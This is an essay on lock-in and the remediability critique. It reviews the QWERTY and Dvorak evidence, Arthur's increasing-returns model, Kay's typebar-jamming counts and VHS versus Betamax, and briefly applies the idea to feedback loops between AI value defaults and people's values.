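# The remediability critique of lock-in, from the QWERTY keyboard to AI value defaults

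## How a standard can become locked in: the QWERTY argument

Lock-in is the persistence of an arrangement because leaving it is costly or requires many people to move together. Economists took up the idea in the 1980s, largely through the work of Paul David and W. Brian Arthur. The QWERTY keyboard, named for the first six letters of its top row, made the idea famous. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that typists and manufacturers settled on this layout in the 1890s under the influence of half-forgotten events, and have had an inferior tool ever since. Starting in 1990, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence against the keyboard is poor, and that an inferior outcome is a failure only if the benefits of a feasible change would have exceeded its costs. This second argument, the remediability critique, can also be applied to any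 custom, institution or shared value that seems to have outlived its reasons.

A standard is a shared specification that lets separate things or people work together. One example is a railway's gauge, the distance between its rails. In a survey of path dependence for EH.net, the economic historian Douglas Puffert traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle in England. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from the mines and kept it for his steam railways. Engineers since then have mostly favoured a broader gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's, because a new line must match its neighbours' gauge to exchange trains with them.

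The gauge has increasing returns, meaning it becomes more attractive to each newcomer as more people adopt it. In textbook markets, an option becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway. Good dam sites are limited, so each new dam costs more than the last, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. By contrast, a social network such as Facebook becomes more useful as it grows, and once it had pulled ahead of Myspace, its larger size drew in still more users.

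Where returns increase, there is usually more than one equilibrium, a state that nobody gains by being the only one to leave. Driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is driving on the right. A driver who switches sides alone risks a crash, even if the whole country would be better off driving on the other side. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) describes people in this position as content to keep doing what they do, though they would be happier doing something else if everybody else did it too.

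The equilibrium a society reaches may depend on the order of past events as well as on present conditions, which is called path dependence. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. At first, drivers use both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and the remaining drivers follow. A visitor who knew every driver's preferences could predict that all would end up on the same side, but not which side it would be.

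As David and Arthur use the term, lock-in begins when events have brought a society so close to one equilibrium that it will not leave on its own, though an outside shock can still dislodge it. In 2000, David gave the example of the American telephone industry, where microwave transmission arrived in the 1950s and undermined a system of regulation that had seemed permanent. The term does not imply that the equilibrium is bad.

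### David's account of the keyboard

David's 1985 account starts with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who, with two friends, applied for a patent on a writing machine in October 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, swung up from below and struck paper that the typist could not see. If two bars rose in quick succession, they tended to clash and jam, and every further keystroke then printed the same letter until someone lifted the carriage to look. Over the next six years, Sholes moved the keys out of alphabetical order by trial and error to make the clashes rarer. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture. Its mechanics made the last changes, which included moving R to the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name TYPE WRITER using only that row.

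Historians have since contested this part of the story. Yasuoka and Yasuoka (2010), in *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*, trace the layout to the needs of telegraph operators transcribing Morse code, and they note that E and R, a very common pair in English, sat next to each other among the typebars. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue instead that the layout was a deliberate and nearly optimal solution to jamming. Neither account much weakens David's argument, which requires only that the original reasons for the layout, whatever they were, no longer applied by the time everyone adopted it.

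For some years hardly anyone bought the QWERTY typewriter, which cost $125 and came out during a depression. By 1878 the enterprise was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Meanwhile, other inventors had found ways to avoid jamming. Lucien Crandall's typewriter of 1879 carried its type on a revolving sleeve, so it had no typebars to clash. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer also had no typebars, and they sold well with a keyboard called the "Ideal". Its home row was DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

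According to David, touch typing turned QWERTY's small lead into a standard. The method appeared in the late 1880s. Typists memorised the positions of the keys instead of hunting and pecking with four fingers, and from the start teachers adapted the method to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. The main makers of machines without typebars had no mechanical reason to use QWERTY, but between 1895 and 1905 they began to offer it, by then known in the trade as "the Universal", in place of the Ideal keyboard.

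David explains the outcome by three conditions. One is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system are useful only if they fit together. A typewriter was of little use to an office without a typist who knew its keyboard, and typists needed offices that had the machines they had learned on. Employers owned the typewriters but not the typists' skill, so few would pay to train staff on a better keyboard when a trained typist could leave for a competitor.

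In David's account, economies of scale arise across the whole system of machines, typists and schools. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists slightly more reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it made QWERTY machines slightly more useful to offices. He compares the process to drawing a coloured ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. Arthur and two co-authors had proved that, in a version with strong enough feedback, the share of one colour approaches 100 percent with probability one, with the early draws having the most influence on which colour it is. Expectations can widen a small lead, because people who expect a keyboard to win have a reason to learn it now.

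The remaining condition is quasi-irreversible investment, meaning money or effort that its owner cannot easily take back and put to another use. Typists' habits were becoming harder to change just as newer mechanisms made keyboards cheaper to change. A manufacturer with an odd layout could win customers at small cost by switching to QWERTY, while a typist trained on QWERTY could not switch to another layout so easily. Manufacturers therefore adapted their keyboards to the typists.

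Together, these conditions explain why nobody moves first. Shalizi (1995), in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, supposes that everyone would benefit if all changed keyboards together, even after paying for the change. A firm that changes alone still loses, because it bears the cost of retraining at once and gives up the advantages of the common layout, while its competitors do neither. David concluded that competition among people free to choose had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His argument doesn't require manufacturers to conspire or customers to be stupid.

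### Arthur's model of two kinds of adopter

Arthur's 1983 paper sets out the general logic behind the story in a model simple enough to check by hand. Two techniques, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People come to the market one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must make an immediate and permanent choice. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. They arrive in random order. Each weighs personal taste against the number of people who have already adopted each technique and ignores what later arrivals may do. Nobody owns either technique, so nobody can cut its price to win early customers.

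Puffert supplies convenient numbers, adapted from a later version of the model. Before anyone has adopted anything, an R-type would get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and an S-type 8 from A and 10 from B. Every 10 adopters of a technique raise its payoff by 1 for whoever comes next, so each single adopter adds 0.1. Write *a* and *b* for the numbers who have adopted A and B so far. An S-type will go against personal taste and take A when

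8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, that is, when *a* − *b* > 20.

With 50 people already using B, the S-type's choice changes as follows.

| Adopters of A | A's lead over B | S-type's payoff from A | S-type's payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 13 | 15 | B |
| 60 | 10 | 14 | 15 | B |
| 70 | 20 | 15 | 15 | either |
| 71 | 21 | 15.1 | 15 | A |
| 80 | 30 | 16 | 15 | A |

Once A leads by more than 20, the S-types choose it too. The R-types already preferred it, so every later arrival adds to A's lead. The same happens with B if it gets more than 20 ahead.

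Until that point the lead behaves like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game, rising by one when an R-type arrives and falling by one when an S-type does. This is a random walk, and the two points of no return are its absorbing barriers. The walk reaches one of them with probability one, so the techniques cannot share the market forever. From a level start, each has an even chance of winning. If people who are indifferent follow their own taste, the standard formula for such walks gives an average of 21 × 21, or 441, arrivals before the walk reaches a barrier. A later restatement, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the general rule that the lead must pass the difference in taste divided by the gain from each adopter, here 2 divided by 0.1, or 20. If each adopter added only 0.01, the lead would have to pass 200, and lock-in would take far longer.

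This result depends on increasing returns. If each adoption instead lowered the payoff to the next person, as with Norwegian dams, a technique that got ahead would lose its appeal and later arrivals would turn to the other one. The two shares would then settle near one half, whatever the order of arrival.

The model also shows why a small subsidy fails once a market is locked in. When A leads by 25, an S-type gains only 0.5 by choosing A over B, so a modest subsidy to B would change the decision. When A leads by 100, even people who prefer B gain 8 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 1 or 2 would not change anyone's choice.

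Even so, neither outcome is worse for everyone. If A wins, each S-type gets 2 less than they would have had with the same number of people using B, and if B wins, the R-types bear the equivalent loss. With equal numbers of each type, the total payoff is the same either way, though each type would care a good deal about which one won. (In another version of Arthur's model, everyone does end up with the poorer technique.) Some of his examples are as harmless as the version here. The clock that Uccello painted in Florence cathedral in 1443 has a hand that runs anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550, apparently without harming anyone.

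### Three separate claims

The QWERTY story combines three claims: that historical events determined the outcome, that the outcome is worse than an alternative, and that somebody could have corrected it. Each claim needs different evidence, but much of the dispute has come from treating proof or disproof of one as if it settled the others.

According to David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, showing that history decided the outcome means showing that several paths were open at some moment, that each would have lasted once taken, and that one was taken without anybody giving much weight to the consequences now in dispute. For the keyboard, that moment is the late 1880s and the 1890s, and the record has gaps. Puffert thinks much depends on how far independent schools taught touch typing and how far manufacturers did, a question that nobody has properly answered.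 If manufacturers could easily have trained typists on their own layouts, Remington's head start in the schools would have mattered less. Yasuoka and Yasuoka report that five leading manufacturers came under the common ownership of a trust in 1893, that all five adopted QWERTY, and that it was the de facto standard by 1898. In this account, QWERTY's adoption looks rather less like the sum of scattered decisions than it does in David's, although early accidents could still have favoured the layout that the trust took up.

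Even if David is entirely right on this point, it does not follow that QWERTY is a bad keyboard. A country that drives on the left because of some forgotten accident is no worse off for it. David (2005) himself distinguishes lock-in from inefficiency and reserves the term "QWERTY-effects" for lock-in to an inefficient equilibrium. To show that QWERTY is inferior, one must compare it with a rival, usually the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1936. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the typing experiments on which David relied. In his 1999 paper, David tries to shift the burden of proof. He argues that where there are increasing returns, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market picked the best option, so those who believe it did should show it. He is right about the presumption, but this does not show that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout.

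The claim that somebody could have put the outcome right is harder to establish. An inferior outcome is remediable if some feasible arrangement could improve it, with gains above all costs, including the costs of organising the change. A better keyboard might exist and still fail this test if retraining millions of typists and persuading them all to switch together cost more than the change was worth. Liebowitz and Margolis built their case on this test, and David's own evidence helped them. He cited US Navy trials in which the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was recovered within ten days of full-time work. If that were so, a large employer would hardly need to wait for others to switch, or worry much about typists who left after a year. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked in 1999 why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch. David called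 the question circular, since it assumes that markets correct their own failures. That is fair as a general complaint, because what is profitable for a single firm can differ from what would benefit everyone. But it is a weak answer if the cost is recovered in ten days, because the larger and quicker the gain from switching, the more the failure to switch needs explaining.

### From keyboards to values

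David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument from techniques to conventions and institutions, which also depend on people's expectations of one another. With AI systems, the argument might extend to values as well. A value default is the moral or political stance, tone or priority that an AI system shows when the user has not asked for another. Human–AI value feedback is the loop in which AI systems learn values from people, influence people, and learn again from the people they influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe such a loop between the public and large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the loop for personal assistants, where the assistant keeps updating its estimate of the user's values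 while the user drifts toward that estimate. A value equilibrium is a state of the loop in which people's values and the AI's defaults support each other and neither tends to move. Such an equilibrium might be harmless, like the convention of driving on one side of the road. A bad one could arise without anyone choosing it, and would again raise the question that Liebowitz and Margolis put to David, of whether any feasible change would have been worth the expense and effort, and who would have had a reason to make it.

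## Was QWERTY, or VHS, the worse standard?

Whether QWERTY is an inferior keyboard depends on the task, the machine, the date, and whether the comparison includes retraining. A layout that seldom jammed a typewriter in 1873 might still be slow for a trained typist, and jamming is irrelevant on a laptop. The economist Neil Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), separates how well a layout suits the machine from how well it suits the typist. Beginners have to learn some layout anyway, so they only need to know which gives better results for the same effort. For someone who already types on QWERTY, the improvement must also make up for the weeks spent getting back to their old speed. A layout could therefore be better for every beginner and still not be worth switching to for anyone who already types on QWERTY.

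Most of the evidence compares QWERTY with Dvorak's layout of 1936, which put the vowels under the left hand and the common consonants under the right, with the most frequent letters on the home row, where the fingers rest. In *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, Parkinson (1972), an enthusiast who had converted his own typewriter, estimated that this layout increased output by 30 to 50 percent. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative.

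### Typists who changed keyboards

The most striking figures for Dvorak's layout come from a 1944 US Navy study, the source of the ten-day payback that David cited. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article by Liebowitz and Margolis in *Reason*, describes the study. They couldn't find it at the Library of Congress or the National Archives, but eventually found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International. Fourteen Navy typists practised for two hours a day on overhauled typewriters with Dvorak's layout. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY instead. They started at 29 words a minute and gained 28 percent, which would put them at about 37.

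The Navy scored the two groups differently. Three of the QWERTY typists had a net speed of zero at the start, so the Navy used the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests as its starting speed and the average of its last four as its final speed. For the Dvorak group, it used the first and last tests. Because people improve during training, averaging raises the starting figure and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated from the report's footnotes that averaging at the start alone had cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. If the true gain was about twice the reported one, it was roughly 16 words a minute, against 24 for the Dvorak group. Averaging at the end reduced the measured gain further, but the report doesn't give enough information to calculate by how much.

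It is also hard to tell whether the groups were alike. The Dvorak group had dexterity scores 15 points above average and IQs only two points below, yet its members typed far below the Navy's standard of competence, so they would probably have improved quickly with any decent training. The report gives no such scores for the QWERTY group, and no information about its trainers or the condition of its machines. Its foreword mentions two earlier experiments and dismisses them as not "truly fair tests".

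August Dvorak was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert during the war, and according to Galbraith and Kay he both ran the study and wrote the report. He held the patent on the layout and had received at least $130,000 from a Carnegie body for earlier keyboard research. A financial interest doesn't make a result false, but the study's design left a lot of room for choices that could favor his layout. The Navy was convinced enough to ask for bids on 2,000 typewriters with the new layout. According to Parkinson, the Treasury's procurement division refused the request, for reasons Dvorak's supporters never found satisfactory.

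Dvorak's other evidence has similar problems. His 1936 book compared seventh- and eighth-grade pupils learning his layout at a University of Chicago laboratory school with QWERTY pupils at ordinary high schools. The two groups had lessons of different lengths and took different tests. Even so, the Dvorak pupils' advantage seemed to shrink as training went on. In Tacoma, Washington, 2,700 school pupils took courses on the new layout in the 1930s, and Parkinson reports that they learned it in a third of the usual time. But the organisers deliberately chose pupils who wanted to type for their own use, and who may have been keener than most. Nine of Dvorak's typists won twenty awards at the International Commercial Schools Contest of 1935, but his coaching may have helped them as much as his keyboard did. In an Australian Post Office study of 1953, the layout showed no advantage until the experimenters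 changed the procedure to "remove psychological impediments to superior performance".

By the mid-1950s the US government was considering a general switch to the Dvorak keyboard. The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, commissioned a test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists trained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old QWERTY speed. Strong then brought in ten QWERTY typists of matching skill and gave each group further training on its own keyboard. The QWERTY group improved faster and was more accurate. Strong concluded in 1956 that his findings could not justify the switch.

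In Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis call Strong's trial the most compelling evidence against Dvorak's layout, but it has weaknesses too. Parkinson quotes a letter of September 1949 in which Strong said he had developed a great deal of material on raising output with the standard keyboard, and was "out to exploit it to its very utmost" in opposition to a change. Parkinson adds that much of the class material was apparently lost or destroyed after the trial, so nobody can recheck Strong's scores as Liebowitz and Margolis rechecked the Navy's. Both of the best-known studies therefore came from men with a position to defend, though only Dvorak owned a patent.

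Two later trials cast doubt on the Navy's figures, and neither relies on Strong. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak's layout after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists reached 97.6 percent of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout.

| Trial | Hours on Dvorak's layout | Speed compared with before | QWERTY group given extra training |
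|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1944 | 83 | 75 percent faster | 18 typists, 28 percent faster, scored differently |
| Strong, 1956 | over 100 | about the same | 10 typists, who then improved faster than the Dvorak group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 | 2.6 percent faster | none |
| Oregon State, 1978 | 100 | 2.4 percent slower | none |

In three of the four trials, typists needed roughly 100 hours to get back to their starting speed. The Navy's trial was the exception, perhaps partly because its typists started at 32 words a minute and had less skill to lose. The small gain at Western Electric may not be due to the layout at all, since experienced typists also get faster with another 100 hours of practice on QWERTY.

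These trials are much better evidence about the cost of switching than about which layout is better in the long run. Liebowitz and Margolis go too far when they suggest that Strong's results also imply that typists would eventually be faster on QWERTY. His Dvorak typists had at most a few months' practice and were working against their QWERTY habits. Separating a layout's merits from the difficulty of changing to it would require teaching beginners. Parkinson proposed a suitable experiment with four classes running for at least a year: beginners on each layout, experienced typists retraining on Dvorak, and experienced typists with extra practice on QWERTY.

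### How much faster could a better layout be?

Ergonomists have tried to estimate the difference from the movements of hands and fingers. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most. Donald Norman, a leading authority in the field, reviewed several studies and put QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10 percent. A. Miller and J. Thomas of IBM concluded that no alternative had a "realistically significant advantage" for general typing.

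West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, measured speed directly by having eight experienced QWERTY typists, with speeds from 45 to 81 words a minute, type frequent letter pairs on both keyboards. They were 4.0 percent faster on the Dvorak. Typing a single pair takes much less relearning than typing a whole document, so the method avoids most of the problem that affected the retraining trials. It may also miss effects that appear when pairs are combined into words. West recommended further research on whether the difference varies with the typist's skill.

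Suppose, in line with these estimates, that a typist who switches from QWERTY spends 100 hours regaining the old speed and then types 4 percent faster. Making up those 100 hours would take about 2,500 hours of typing, which is more than a year for someone who types full time and about ten years for someone who types for an hour each working day. With Norman's 10 percent, it would take about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time typing. Even these figures overstate the benefit of switching, because they ignore the improvement that 100 more hours on QWERTY would have brought.

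Galbraith and Kay doubt that Dvorak's layout has even a small advantage. Typists are generally faster when they type successive letters with different hands, because one hand can move into position while the other strikes. Parkinson had claimed this alternation as a strength of Dvorak's layout, which puts vowels on one side and consonants on the other. Galbraith and Kay found that six of the ten most frequent letter pairs in English and four of the five most frequent triples alternate between hands on QWERTY. They also found QWERTY more efficient overall than Dvorak's layout and three other designs.

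Fifteen combinations are too few to settle this. Typing "the" and "and" alternates between hands on QWERTY, whereas Dvorak's layout gives T, H, N and D all to the right hand. But Dvorak's layout alternates hands on "er", "on" and "in", while QWERTY gives both letters to the same hand. The result can easily depend on the choice of combinations, so a count over a large sample of ordinary text would be more convincing.

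The typists have changed as well. Dvorak designed his layout for people who touch-typed with all ten fingers, often in typing pools where faster typing meant more output. Galbraith and Kay cite a 2018 study by Dhakal and colleagues, who recorded 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers. Few even of the trained typists used all ten fingers, and self-taught typists with their own finger patterns could be almost as fast as trained ones. The largest group were slow, careful typists, for whom a few percent more speed would hardly matter.

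Computer users can also rearrange their keys in software, yet few have adopted Dvorak's layout or newer ones such as Colemak, which Shai Coleman designed in 2006. Liebowitz and Margolis, like Galbraith and Kay, treat this as evidence that QWERTY is good enough. It does suggest that most people don't expect to gain enough to justify relearning, but it is weak evidence that the gain is zero. Software removes the cost of new equipment, but switching still takes the hundred hours of practice, and anyone who switches will still find QWERTY on other people's computers.

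### What Kay's counts show about jamming

For his own evidence, Kay asked how often each layout would have used neighbouring typebars one after the other, which tended to make them jam. Repeated trials on an 1896 Remington No. 7 typewriter confirmed that a gap of one typebar between two letters was enough to prevent this. On that machine the typebars hang in a circle. Levers connect the top two rows of keys to one half of the circle, alternating between rows, and the bottom two rows to the other half. Numbers and punctuation marks separate the letters in the top half, but in the bottom half sixteen letters hang side by side in the order QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK.

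Those sixteen letters form fifteen neighbouring pairs, and each pair can occur in either order, as with DC and CD. Kay searched the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*, about 135,000 words long, for all thirty combinations and found 158 occurrences, or about one in 860 words. He then did the same for the letters that would have been neighbours if the machine had used other layouts. The total was 5,099 for Dvorak's layout, or one in 27 words, and 9,649 for an alphabetical one, or one in 14.

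The machine of 1873 had a slightly different layout, with M, C and X in other places. Kay's *QWERTY and the search for optimality* (2013) gives counts for that version from Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*: 146 for QWERTY and 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. A difference this large is unlikely to be luck. Sholes seems to have chosen neighbours that rarely meet in English words. H and N, for instance, are both very common, but hardly any words contain them side by side. Anyone using an early Remington would have been much better off with QWERTY, whatever the ergonomic merits of Dvorak's layout.

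QWERTY was still not the best possible layout for such a machine. Two patents that Sholes filed later, in 1881 and 1889, together describe a layout that would have produced 59 risky pairs in Twain's book, against 238 for the version of QWERTY on the Remington No. 7. Kay used modern search tools to rearrange a few more letters and brought the number down to zero. These were small improvements, since QWERTY had already removed 97.7 percent of the risky pairs that an alphabetical keyboard would have produced.

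The comparison with Dvorak's layout is also somewhat unfair, because Dvorak was not designing for that machine. Two-thirds of his layout's 5,099 pairs involve the letter W, which would have hung between H and T. By Kay's counts, just exchanging W with Z would have cut the total by more than half, to about 2,400, though that is still many times QWERTY's figure.

Kay concludes that if history were rerun, QWERTY would beat Dvorak's layout every time. He is probably right about a contest on Remington's machine in the 1870s, but nobody was selling Dvorak's layout then. A count of clashing typebars also cannot explain why the makers of machines without typebars gave up their own keyboards for QWERTY. Explaining that still requires something like David's argument about trained typists.

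The history of typewriters after 1896 fits David's account rather well. In 1897 Underwood introduced a machine whose typebars struck the front of the roller, so that typists could see what they were typing. This arrangement undid Sholes's spacing of the typebars, and QWERTY now jammed often. Kay reports that Dvorak's layout performed better than QWERTY on these machines. Underwood had adopted QWERTY anyway because, in Kay's account, it was already locked in for the reasons that David and Arthur describe. Jamming remained a nuisance until 1961, when IBM's Selectric replaced the typebars with a ball-shaped printing element. Judged by jamming, QWERTY was the worse of the two layouts from 1936 until then, although it would have been far better in 1873.

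In 2013, Arthur, Margolis and J-P. Vergne replied to Kay's first paper on these counts. Margolis suggested applying the method to French and German, and Kay did so, adding Italian and Spanish. The Italian keyboard swaps Z and W, among other changes. In Manzoni's novel *I Promessi Sposi*, which has many words like *piazza* and *grazie*, the pairs affected by that swap occur 3,375 times with QWERTY's arrangement and 3 times with the Italian one. The French and German versions also did better than QWERTY in their own languages. Somebody, most likely at Remington, seems to have adapted the keyboard carefully to each language.

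Spanish is the exception. In a novel by José María de Pereda, the same kind of count gives 1,330 for QWERTY and zero for the French layout. Spanish-speaking countries adopted QWERTY even though the French layout already existed and would have jammed less. Kay suggests that the market was too small to justify a special version and that American exporters then determined the choice. The Spanish case weakens Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that QWERTY's spread abroad, where its early lead should have counted for little, is a sign of its quality.

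Arthur observed that QWERTY had become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. According to Kay, Vergne replied that positive feedback is not confined to inferior products. Kay accepts that increasing returns locked QWERTY in, and argues only that they locked in a good design. His findings on the early Remingtons are all consistent with this.

Galbraith and Kay's 2025 article adds evidence from about six hundred letters and documents belonging to James Densmore, Sholes's business partner. They found only a few minor references to the keyboard's layout, and infer that the two men were guarding the principle behind it as a trade secret, which a patent would have required them to disclose. That is possible, but the letters would look much the same if Sholes and Densmore had thought the layout unimportant. The letters are more useful as evidence about speed. In 1879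 Sholes reckoned that nobody could type more than 30 words a minute on the machine if each finger had to go deliberately to the bottom of its stroke. At that speed, the mechanism held typists back more than the layout did.

### VHS and Betamax

Home video recorders are the other famous example, and here too, which standard was worse depends on the task. Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and VHS won. In 1990 Arthur discussed the case as a thought experiment in which video shops stocked more films for the system with more users, and new buyers chose the system with more films to rent. He added tentatively that if Betamax had the better picture, as people commonly believed, the market had not made the best choice.

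Sony chose a more compact cassette and JVC a longer playing time. Early Betamax cassettes could not hold a whole American football game, so a sharper picture would have been of little use to someone who wanted to record one. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that playing time decided the contest. They also presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers, and Puffert thinks they refuted the idea that the worse system won. In 2002 Liebowitz added that a larger cassette allows the tape to run faster for any given playing time, and that a faster tape gives a better picture. If so, the larger VHS cassette remained an advantage even after Sony's cassettes could hold a football game. Betamax had also reached the market first, which counts against any theory in which an early start decides the outcome.

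Positive feedback still mattered. Cusumano and colleagues, whose 1992 study Puffert summarises, found that film rental became important only after VHS already had a strong lead, so it cannot explain how the lead began. They attribute the early lead to VHS's longer playing time, JVC's decision to share its system with several major competitors, and the speed with which that group built manufacturing capacity. After that, manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. The rental market later completed the shift to VHS, which is why Sony withdrew Betamax altogether rather than keep selling it to a minority who preferred it. VHS seems to have benefited from increasing returns without being the worse standard.

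### QWERTY's rivals and the teaching of typing

For a trained touch typist, QWERTY's disadvantage today is probably between zero and 10 percent. That estimate doesn't explain how QWERTY first won, against the other keyboards of the 1880s and 1890s and before Dvorak's layout existed.

Popular accounts often credit QWERTY's success to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a touch typist on a Remington, easily beat Louis Taub, who hunted and pecked on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found that such contests were common and that McGurrin had serious rivals. In New York that August, he won with 95.8 words a minute, only 0.6 more than May Orr. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and George McBride, also on a Caligraph, typed 129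 blindfolded.

Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the other keyboards competed and "just couldn't surpass QWERTY". The contests are good evidence that the keyboards competed, but not that QWERTY was faster. The tests varied too much for their scores to rank the keyboards, and the highest scores belong to a keyboard that lost out to QWERTY. Puffert points out that David had claimed little for the Cincinnati contest. In David's account, it mainly helped to show that touch typing worked, at a time when teachers taught the method only for QWERTY. There is some doubt that touch typing was taught only for QWERTY, since McBride, who used a Caligraph, could hardly have typed blindfolded without knowing the keys by touch.

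QWERTY's success may have depended on who taught typists. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that typewriter makers in these years sold mostly to offices that had no typists yet, so a maker with an unusual keyboard could have trained typists and supplied them with the machine. They note that manufacturers were still running placement services for typists in 1923. Puffert replies that they give no evidence that manufacturers offered training while QWERTY was becoming dominant, and by 1923 it had been the standard for about 25 years. If the makers of rival keyboards did train typists in the 1890s and lost anyway, offices probably saw some merit in QWERTY itself. But if independent schools did nearly all the teaching, and taught QWERTY, those makers could have lost even with a better keyboard.

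## When an inferior outcome counts as a failure

Adopting a worse standard is not necessarily a mistake, since the people who adopted it may have had no way of knowing its rival's advantages. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis sorted claims about path dependence into three degrees, according to whether there was a loss and whether anyone could have avoided it. They accused other economists of finding good evidence for the two weaker degrees and then writing as if it supported the strongest.

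### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate all three degrees with invented versions of the contest between two video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS. In each version, the market settles on one format, and early purchases help decide which.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and affects which choices are available later, but no alternative would have brought greater total benefits, net of costs and discounted to present value. For example, if VHS and Betamax were equally good and VHS won by accident, leaving VHS would later be expensive, but nobody would be worse off than with Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis also include a person who once parted their hair on the left on a whim and has done so ever since.

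Second-degree path dependence involves a loss that nobody could have known about or avoided. Suppose VHS took over the market before anyone knew that Betamax would soon offer five-hour tapes and a much better picture. Buyers would later regret the outcome, but VHS would have been the right choice given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis call such outcomes regrettable and costly to change, but not inefficient "in any meaningful sense". They add cases where people learn of something better, but changing the institutions involved would cost too much.

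In third-degree path dependence, the loss was known and remediable. Suppose most buyers preferred Betamax from the beginning, but none knew that the others did, and a slim early lead for VHS grew into dominance. Or suppose everyone now knows that switching to Betamax would be worth the cost, but nobody switches.

The definition covers any feasible improvement that "exists or existed", so whether an outcome counts can depend on the date. A format that people reasonably chose in 1977 could become a third-degree case in 1987 if by then they knew that switching was worth its full cost but did not switch. In a 1998 entry for the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, Liebowitz and Margolis explain that a missed chance matters for judging whether a market failed, but not for policy, which can only affect future choices.

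Some of the later confusion began with the 1995 article. Its abstract describes third-degree path dependence as implying "irremediable error", while the body defines it as remediable error. The abstract's wording must be a slip, because the argument depends on a remedy being available. David nevertheless used "irremediable" for the third degree when he attacked the classification in 2000.

The legal scholar Mark Roe proposed a similar scale in 1996, with weak, semi-strong and strong forms. Liebowitz and Margolis summarise the strong form, the most serious of the three, as a highly inefficient outcome that people cannot correct. Under their own definitions, an outcome that nobody can correct is only second-degree path dependence, which they do not count as a failure.

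### Where the test comes from

The economist Oliver Williamson introduced the term "remediability" in 1993 and proposed it as the standard for public policy debates. Under this standard, a critic has to name a specific replacement and count the cost of administering it. Liebowitz and Margolis name Harold Demsetz, Ronald Coase, Guido Calabresi and Carl Dahlman as economists and lawyers who took similar positions.

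Demsetz argued that a real institution should be compared with alternatives that could also exist, rather than with an ideal. He called comparison with an ideal the nirvana approach. Any real market falls short of one in which everybody is fully informed and bargaining costs nothing. A real government agency also falls short of an ideal agency, so the market's shortfall is no reason to prefer the agency.

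*The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001) applies Coase's explanation of why inefficiencies persist to the case of standards. If finding partners, bargaining and enforcing agreements cost nothing, the people who stood to gain from a better standard could always compensate those who stood to lose, and the inefficiency would disappear. Where an inefficiency persists, these transaction costs must be the reason. Dahlman argued that they are all ultimately costs of information. Liebowitz and Margolis count transaction costs like any other cost. If organising a change of video format required finding out every recorder owner's plans, that expense would count against the change, just as the price of new machines would.

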